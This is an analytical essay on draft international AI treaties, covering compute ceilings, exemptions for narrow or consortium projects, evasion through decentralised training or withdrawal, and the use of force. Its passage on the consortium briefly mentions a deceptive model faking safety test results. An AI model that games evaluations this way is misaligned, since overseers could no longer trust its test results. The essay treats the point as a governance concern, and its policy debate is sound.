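Testing a finished model for safety is not training, so it needs no exception. However, inspectors might want to train a copy of an old model to bring out its hidden abilities, and the draft caps such post-training at 10²³ operations. The exception covers only runs "larger than the Strict Threshold", which is 10²⁴, so an evaluation that needed 5 × 10²³ operations would exceed the post-training cap without qualifying for the exception. The article should name both limits.

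The clause could also permit a joint project that its drafters oppose, without any of the safeguards that supporters of such projects propose. The Director-General owes the post to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. If both wanted to build a joint model for cyber defence, trained with 10²⁶ operations, the Director-General could declare it safe, and no other state could veto the decision. Article I would still forbid them to seek superintelligence, but they could deny that this was their aim.

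Aguirre gives a better model for defining harmless systems, although he uses his definitions for a different purpose. He would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim need not prove fault. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system meets one of these descriptions:

- "weak", or roughly below expert level at its intended tasks;
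- "narrow", with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks for which the developer designed and trained it;
- "passive", or barely able to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification;
- small, with compute at least ten times below his ceilings;
- guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable.

An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's evidence, though credible compute estimates would be enough for a small system. This would not exempt any system from the proposal's ceiling of 10²⁷, because its top tier covers "any model" above that limit, including narrow ones.

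His definition of "passive" is useful for treaty drafters because it takes into account what a system could do after someone altered it. MIRI's exception does not, which matters in the following case.

### A driving model that learns other skills

A company might want to train a driving model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Aguirre notes that relatively small systems can drive fairly reliably, but that a safety-critical task needs extensive knowledge of the world. The company would therefore spend half its operations on general text and video and half on driving. Aguirre expects developers to divide their budgets this way under a compute limit. The general half alone would use 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the MIRI draft's ceiling.

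Self-driving vehicles are on the list of approved uses, so the Director-General authorises the run and neither power objects. The company must still hand over its code and data, use only approved techniques and get both inspectors' signatures. The inspectors notice the general text in the data but accept the explanation that a car must understand road signs, police instructions and the behaviour of children.

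Suppose the Director-General has approved a company's plan to build a driving model, and halfway through training, a saved copy of the model writes working programs and answers legal questions well. The technical body may order a pause, subject to a veto, but the draft doesn't make the permission lapse. The company can say that it is still building a driving model, as approved.

It is also unclear whether the technical body may test the finished model. Its power to test covers only training within Article IV's limits, and the company could argue that an authorised run above the ceiling was outside those limits. The power should cover every authorised run, since the largest new models in the world will come from these runs.

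Once training ends, the company decides to sell the model as a general assistant. It could adapt the model with just under 10²² operations, for which it needs no approval. If the model has 100 billion parameters, that is enough for about 17 billion tokens of conversation and other examples. The draft has several other provisions that might apply, but none clearly stops the sale:

- The presumption that an illegal run aims at superintelligence does not apply, because the technical body authorised this one.
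- The research ban mainly restricts new methods, and the company used approved ones.
- Article I forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", but the agreement itself allowed the run.

The company would then own a general model four times larger than its competitors could lawfully train, so they would all start applying for permission to build driving models.

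The draft says that exempt runs take place "with CTB oversight", so a careful Director-General could attach conditions, but the treaty should require them. Each permission should state the maximum number of operations, the kinds of data and the permitted use. The CTB should test for general abilities at fixed points. If it finds them, the permission should end, and the company should have to stop training and surrender every copy of the model. The company should not install the large model in cars, where anyone could extract it. It could instead install a smaller model trained on the large model's driving decisions, provided the CTB tested that model too.

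These conditions would make exceptions less attractive, but few narrow projects seem to need one. AlphaFold used about a five-thousandth of the compute the ceiling allows. The specialised projects most likely to need more than 10²⁴ operations are those that depend on broad knowledge, and these are also the most likely to produce a general model. Drafters could reasonably leave out the exception for large runs and keep only the clause's faster approval for runs below the ceiling.

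### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) and suggest that its monopoly begin at 10²⁴ operations. They write that narrow systems elsewhere "would remain unaffected", but a compute threshold doesn't distinguish narrow systems from general ones, so a driving model trained above the threshold would be illegal outside the consortium.

The consortium would start with models of about GPT-4's ability and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would move slowly to more capable models if it succeeded, and stop and wait for new evidence if it failed. Its staff would work at an isolated site, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, after strict background checks. All member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific tools like AlphaFold.

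Miotti helped write that proposal, but his treaty contains no such exemption. Its introduction describes an international organisation overseeing a moratorium as a "promising proposal", so he probably left the question of an exemption to later negotiations over an agency. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil again argue for the consortium.

Opponents of the exemption put the two possibilities as a dilemma:

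1. Models above the ceiling are either dangerous or not dangerous.
2. If they are dangerous, it is because nobody knows how to control them. An international laboratory doesn't know either, so it should not build them.
3. If they are not dangerous, states will want to build them for defence, medicine and other important purposes, and will not see why only the laboratory may do so.
4. The exemption is therefore either unsafe or impossible to justify.

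They also argue on political grounds that people can understand a limit nobody may cross, but a rule that makes an exception for one trusted group invites everyone else to ask why they are considered less responsible.

The first premise is too simple. A ceiling reflects uncertainty about which models are dangerous, so the number of runs above it matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each run above the ceiling had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A hundred runs by competing companies would carry a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, and five runs by a single laboratory about 5%. The laboratory would be much safer overall, even with the same risk per run.

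This reply also answers the third premise. Even if governments decided that the world should accept only a few risky training runs, chosen by a joint body, states would still ask for exceptions. The list of exceptions in the MIRI draft shows how quickly they could accumulate. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a version in which the consortium lends computing power to outsiders. That might satisfy a cancer institute, but an army would not want to run a secret project on the consortium's computers.

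The second premise is harder to rebut. If a run above some size were almost certain to be fatal, cutting the number of runs from a hundred to five would achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues are close to this view. They reject a joint global project as an alternative to their plan because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI, or make it reliably pursue what people want. The case for the exemption therefore depends on whether the laboratory could make each run safer.

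### One site, no race and safety research

As supporters say, one secure site would be easier for inspectors to watch, because any large run elsewhere would be illegal and they would not have to check a list of exceptions. But a single site would also hold everything a thief wanted. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which they say kept its secrets from 1942 to 1946 with about 130,000 people working on it, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A stolen model would be more useful than stolen bomb designs, since a thief with enough chips could simply run it.

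Security also does not determine who would command a successful model. Aguirre argues that no existing institution could house such development without inviting attack, because an uncontrolled system would threaten everyone and a controlled one would threaten the controller's rivals. Joint ownership reduces the threat to rivals only if members trust the voting rules, and it does not reassure states outside the consortium. Aguirre allows that governments might one day build a suitable institution but does not expect one soon.

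The reply about racing is stronger. Miotti and Wasil argue in *Taking control* that a global compute cap would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race. A company that pauses for two years may lose its customers, a risk that a monopoly wouldn't face. But this advantage lasts only as long as the ban on everyone else works, and the laboratory could weaken that ban. It would teach hundreds of researchers how to build powerful models, and a government that left the treaty could hire those who were its citizens. The consortium plans to forbid staff to take similar jobs, but such a government would be unlikely to enforce that rule. Members would also press for larger models, because Hausenloy and colleagues' plan would give them a share of enormous economic gains once general systems are safe enough.

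The remaining reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Scher and colleagues agree that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only at advanced levels of capability. They see this as a reason not to experiment at those levels, because humanity might not survive a failure. They also point out that developers have not solved easier versions of the problem, such as stopping users from tricking models into forbidden answers. Researchers could work on those for years with existing models and new ones below the ceiling.

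The consortium's own rule supports starting with that work, since Hausenloy and colleagues want it to match existing models safely before it builds stronger ones. Better algorithms may let it do that first task without an exemption. The rule's weakness is that nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe. The consortium might never train a larger model if it took "provably safe" literally, but if it accepted good test results, it would be relying on evidence that a deceptive model could fake.

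The best compromise would be to found the laboratory under the same ceiling as everyone else. After publishing its evidence, it could request permission for one larger run at a time, and a separate body with no stake in the results would decide. Bilge's second ceiling is also worth keeping because it limits the harm if that body makes a mistake.

### Conditions for ending the ban

None of these authors wants the prohibition to be permanent, but they disagree about what should end it.

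| Text | What somebody must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | "Compelling evidence" that a new agency can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence | The same agency |
| *Taking control* | That further development would be safe and beneficial | World leaders and AI experts |
| Scher and colleagues | Years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project | The Executive Council, by amending the treaty |
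| Aguirre | Something like provable safety guarantees | An international agency |

Miotti's clause has four faults. The agency would judge its own competence, and its researchers would want to continue their work. The clause also lets the agency lift the moratorium for everyone on evidence that the agency can build such systems safely, but that evidence would not show that a company or an army could. Lifting the compute ceiling would leave Article II's ban on human-level AI and superintelligence in force, so the systems the agency had judged safe would still be illegal. Article II also makes no exception for the agency, so the state hosting its laboratory would have to forbid the large models the agency needed to study.

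Under the preamble, states should also have the necessary governance in place before the agency lifts the ceiling. The operative clause omits this condition, so the agency could lift the ceiling for technical reasons before states had decided who should own a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues list conditions for lifting the ban in their paper, but their draft treaty, which has unlimited duration, does not mention them. They say only that the conditions "may include" those in the table, and that leaders might also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power. A later American or Chinese government could therefore propose lifting the ban for any reason, though the other could refuse. If an article of the treaty set out the conditions, a government that wanted to ignore them would at least have to explain why.

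Scher and colleagues' list also narrows the dispute over the consortium, because they reject a joint project now but expect one before the restrictions end. They mainly disagree with Hausenloy and colleagues about the order. The consortium's supporters would build the laboratory first and use its results to establish whether larger models are safe, while Scher and colleagues want the evidence before anybody scales up. But if the hardest problems appear only in much larger models, as Scher and colleagues believe, success with small models can't show that the methods will work on larger ones. Somebody would eventually have to train the first larger model without direct evidence that it was safe.

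Aguirre's standard would be the most convincing if anyone could meet it, and he would also hold a global discussion before going further. But his plan sets a less demanding condition for ending the initial American pause, which the United States may lift if other countries refuse to take similar steps. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might abandon the agreement if they feared that a secret project would succeed first. Mistrust could end a ban well before anyone had solved the technical problem.

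A more workable condition would be that researchers first show they can predict a model's abilities. They could train a series of models below the ceiling, each several times larger than the last, and publish predictions of each model's abilities and failures before training it. If the predictions were accurate for several years, the parties could raise the ceiling by a factor of three and repeat the process. If a model surprised the researchers, the ceiling would stay where it was. Governments could check the results without trusting the people who wanted to build the next model, though accurate predictions would not prove that model safe, since an ability might still appear suddenly.

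## Ways round the limits and the clauses meant to stop them

A developer that cannot get an exception may try to build the same model without technically breaking the treaty, by dividing the project into pieces that are each small enough to be lawful, moving it to a country outside the treaty, or waiting for its own government to leave. It could also break the rules in secret. Scher and colleagues wrote clauses against most of these possibilities, while Miotti relies mainly on reporting and good faith.

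| Way round the limits | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing one project into several runs | No clause | No clause, but the ceiling applies to the finished system |
| Dividing chips into small groups | Parties do not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement" | No clause |
| Pooling small groups at distant sites | Chips "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster | No clause |
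| Dividing work between countries | Parties must not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research" | No clause |
| Working in a non-member state | Chip sales to non-members have "a presumption of denial" | No clause, but members must ban possession and use of the model |
| Building up chips, then leaving | A leaving state "will remove all covered chip clusters" from its territory | Six months' notice |
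| Secrecy | Parties may not use "deliberate concealment measures" | States "self-report" large concentrations of chips |

### Dividing runs and chips

Article IV of the MIRI draft limits each training run separately, and no clause forbids a developer from dividing one project into several runs. Article VIII restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV", but a developer who splits a project into several ordinary runs has not researched a new method.

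The MIRI draft is stricter about chips. Under Article V, groups of chips below the 16-chip limit may stay outside monitored facilities only if nobody networks them into a larger cluster or rotates them "among sites to defeat monitoring". Parties also may not break up a cluster to bring it below the limit. A similar sentence added to Article IV could forbid dividing a project into separate runs to stay below a threshold.

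Whether breaking up a cluster is banned depends on the owner's purpose. Suppose a company keeps 24 H100s in one room and moves 12 of them to another office. The move is a breach if the company wanted to escape the register, but not if the other office needed the chips. The chips end up in the same places either way, so inspectors would need emails or witnesses to tell the difference. The clause also binds only states ("Parties") and does not mention companies.

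A rule based on ownership would avoid the argument about purpose. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or several, would have to register them, and companies under common control would count as one owner. Universities with chips in several departments would have some extra paperwork but could leave the chips where they were.

### Training across distant sites

The 16-chip threshold assumes each group of chips works alone. A group of that size would need about two years to reach the compute ceiling, but many groups could reach it sooner if they can train one model together over the internet.

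Methods such as DiLoCo make it possible to train a model across several sites by greatly reducing the data that the sites exchange. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from decentralised training, in which many scattered owners can pool their chips.

Joining large data centres for one training run does little to weaken the treaty. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Sites that large would all be on the register. Article IV needs only a small correction, because it requires inspectors to be "physically present at the training facility", which assumes that a run has only one.

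Decentralised training is the harder problem, although the runs are still small. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest decentralised pre-training runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousand times less compute than the largest models. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, the largest published run based on DiLoCo. That is just under half of the MIRI ceiling and less than a thousandth of the 10²⁷ that Aguirre proposes.

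Spreading a run over more sites also wastes computation. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run across n sites needs

L = 1.5^(log₈ n)

times the compute of a run in one place. For 10,000 sites, L is about six. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like that scale, so the true loss could be quite different.

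The size of decentralised runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, against about fivefold for the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow by a further 50 to 5,000 times. The lower figure roughly matches a network as powerful as the volunteer project Folding@home at its peak, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The upper figure matches a network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion.

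Epoch AI concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up with the leading companies this decade. This makes evasion less of a concern for laws with thresholds near the frontier. The MIRI ceiling is hundreds of times below the frontier, which makes it safer if everyone obeys it but also easier to exceed with scattered chips.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, examined the institute's proposal and found that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without any site crossing a proposed monitoring threshold. The finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar worry, that large training runs could become physically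 undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving, as the strongest sceptical position on compute governance.

The 16-chip line is too weak to be the main safeguard. Lowering it to eight would only force an evader to use about twice as many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that if developers can pool small clusters, inspectors have to monitor those clusters too.

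The threshold is still worth having because it forces a forbidden project to involve more sites, suppliers and staff, any of which might expose it. But safety depends more on how many chips are missing from the register. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If governments failed to find 1% of those chips, the missing ones could in theory perform 10²⁴ operations in less than a day, even after a sixfold loss of efficiency.

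Rahman recommends limiting the memory of unregistered groups of chips as well as their speed, as the MIRI draft already does. *The Closing Window* suggests the same limit and mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though competent adversaries might evade such checks. Rahman thinks traffic monitoring is likely to fail and puts more trust in chip registers, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Those priorities seem right, since a register works whatever method the developer uses.

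The MIRI draft already makes decentralised training above the threshold unlawful. When groups train a model together, their chips are "networked to perform workloads together", so they form one covered cluster, which must be in a declared facility. Replacing "workloads" with "the training or running of AI models" would still cover decentralised training but exempt volunteer projects such as Folding@home.

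Article VIII also restricts research on decentralised methods that "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities". Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for such research. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its Decoupled DiLoCo system achieved a training result across separate facilities more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, and it wants to use the technique to put idle chips to work. The clause probably covers this research because others could use the method in unmonitored facilities, although Google could argue that its own data centres would all be monitored. However, researchers had already published the original DiLoCo method in 2023.

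### Countries outside the treaty

Article I of the MIRI draft provides that only members may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This cannot bind non-members, because under the general law of treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. Members can, however, refuse to sell chips to non-members and put pressure on those that already have them.

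Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. *The Closing Window* suggests that members might manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but that the regime could fail if those states had enough untracked chips.

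Outsiders may still rent monitored chips in member states. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban outsiders from renting chips or using AI models online. Such a ban is largely unnecessary while the monitoring works.

A company from a member state that rents chips in a non-member state is a harder case. Article IV bars each state from permitting prohibited runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which covers the company itself but perhaps not a subsidiary registered abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by requiring each state to apply its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world. An AI treaty should do the same and also cover foreign companies that those nationals control.

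Work divided between several member states raises a related difficulty. Article VIII's ban on assistance covers only part of it, because the ban applies only to prohibited research. In the drafters' example, a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three states would be responsible.

Suppose companies in three member states train one model together, and each performs 4 × 10²³ operations on its own chips. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁴, is over the ceiling, but each state could argue that its own company stayed below it. American and Chinese inspectors would probably notice, since each company's share is large enough to need their approval. The drafters should still extend the research rule to training, so that each state is responsible for the whole run if anyone on its territory takes part.

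Miotti's draft has no clause on non-members or rented chips, but its ban on possession and use also covers models trained abroad. Under the MIRI draft, a company in a member state could lawfully run a model that outsiders had trained with 10²⁶ operations, provided it was not a superintelligence. If the draft banned the use of such models, training them would become less profitable as more states joined.

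### Leaving with the chips

The withdrawal clause in both drafts comes from arms control treaties. A state may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so each state judges for itself whether it has grounds to leave.

Miotti's draft requires a state that withdraws to give six months' notice and a statement of the events behind its decision, but not to give up any chips. A government could spend years lawfully building data centres, give notice, and start a forbidden run six months later. The draft also commits states to negotiate in good faith to prevent an AI arms race, but a state that had joined those talks would have met that commitment.

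Article XV of the MIRI draft tries to stop a state from leaving the treaty and then training or deploying dangerous systems. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and help the other members confirm that it will be unable to do so. It must also move its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

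Leaving the treaty would do a state great economic harm. The draft's definition of "advanced" chips includes those in nearly every smartphone, so South Korea would lose much of its largest export industry. A state that felt its supreme interests were in danger would be unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

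Two gaps weaken the clause. It sets no date for surrendering chips, so a state could keep them until the last day of the notice period and then refuse to hand them over. It also lets a departing Council member keep its vote, so the United States could give notice and then veto every proposed destination for its own chips. The drafters should require surrender within about 90 days of notice and suspend the departing state's vote on anything that concerns its withdrawal.

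Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures. The United States and China could each install a switch that permanently shuts off the other's clusters, or chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. Permission that lapses is the better design, because the remaining members could stop the chips by not renewing it. But it would need secure hardware that doesn't yet exist, and each government would have to trust the others not to withhold permission in a trade dispute.

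### Secret projects

A treaty can make concealment itself a breach and give outsiders a right to look, though careful wording cannot prevent secrecy. In Article X of the MIRI draft, states promise not to hide activities from each other's satellites and other remote sensors. Whistleblowers can report concealed chips or forbidden training to the Coalition Technical Body, and any contract that forbids this is void. A state that retaliates against a whistleblower violates the treaty.

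Miotti's draft has weaker protection for whistleblowers. It requires states to establish "appropriate protections" for people who report violations to the state or to a trusted international body. Reporting to the state would be useless if the state itself were running a secret project, and the draft does not create an international agency to report to instead.

The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host state must give inspectors access within 24 hours, and officials from another member may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A state can face at most 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

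The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The host must also approve the inspectors, so a state without a veto could delay an inspection by rejecting them. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors to prevent this.

Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty puts the burden on opponents of an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. For a two-member council, the equivalent rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both members objected. Without that change, the procedure would be effective against every country except the two most able to build a dangerous system.

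### Precise rules and purpose clauses

A precise rule makes clear what is allowed, but evaders can also use it to work out how far they can go. A purpose clause covers schemes the drafters did not foresee, but people can disagree in good faith about an actor's purpose, and a hostile government can falsely claim that an actor had a prohibited one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a training run across cloud providers to splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank report. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. Without the ban on splitting, the reporting rule would catch few determined criminals. But tax officials also seized money from small businesses that had merely made many deposits below $10,000. In 2014 they announced that they would generally stop doing so when the money came from a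 legal source.

The MIRI draft combines numerical compute ceilings and a cluster threshold with clauses about purpose. Some of these clauses, such as the ban on splitting clusters "to evade" the threshold, make the limits harder to get round. Article I forbids states to seek superintelligence "by any means", even through a project that stays within the numerical limits. The presumption clause treats a breach of the training limits as proof of a forbidden aim.

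Combining the two kinds of rule is better than relying on either alone, but the draft doesn't match the penalty to the kind of evidence. A breach that inspectors can measure and one that depends on a disputed purpose can both lead to the most severe response in the treaty.

### When a disputed breach could justify force

Article XII allows a state to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the main articles. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The state must publicly explain its action and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

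The draft does not define "credible evidence", and the state that wants to act judges it first. Suppose five universities in a small member state own 12 H100s each and link them to run climate models. On a literal reading, they have formed an undeclared cluster of 60 chips, which breaches Article V. The presumption clause does not apply, because it covers only the training limits. But the United States suspects decentralised training and claims to have supporting intelligence.

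Under Article XI, the small state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. The United States could ask the Council for an inspection of the chips, which would settle the matter. But Article XII lets a state skip gentler measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the United States would decide whether this case qualified. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait, but the text does not require them to.

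The Executive Council reviews every such action afterwards. If its findings need consensus, as its decisions generally do, the United States could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The universities' government would have no court to appeal to, and it would have promised not to retaliate against a justified strike.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed its obstruction of weapons inspectors, as a precedent for using force. The 2003 invasion is a more worrying comparison, because the United States and Britain justified it largely by weapons programmes that searchers later failed to find. The drafters argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules deter violations and limit abuse. That is a fair argument for having an article on force, but it supports tighter conditions than theirs.

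Article XII also has a legal problem under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties and prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, but the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject a broad right to strike first. Non-members have not agreed to Article XII, so an attack on one of them would be lawful only if the Charter already allowed it.

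The drafters could reduce the danger by treating breaches of purpose differently from breaches of numerical limits. Suspicion about a state's purpose would justify demands for information, an inspection and, if the state did not cooperate, sanctions. Force would be allowed only if inspectors had confirmed a breach of a numerical limit, or if the state had refused them entry for more than 24 hours. A refusal is easy to prove, so the dispute would no longer depend on what the state intended.

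This would delay the response to a real emergency. In 24 hours, 100,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the MIRI ceiling but far below the largest runs of 2025. A one-day delay is worth accepting to avoid an attack on a climate laboratory. States could still act sooner under whatever right of self-defence they have under the Charter, but the treaty would not excuse them in advance.

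Miotti's draft avoids these problems by leaving out the use of force. States would instead negotiate or turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. This would make small states safer from a mistaken attack, but it would also let a large state ignore a well-founded accusation indefinitely.
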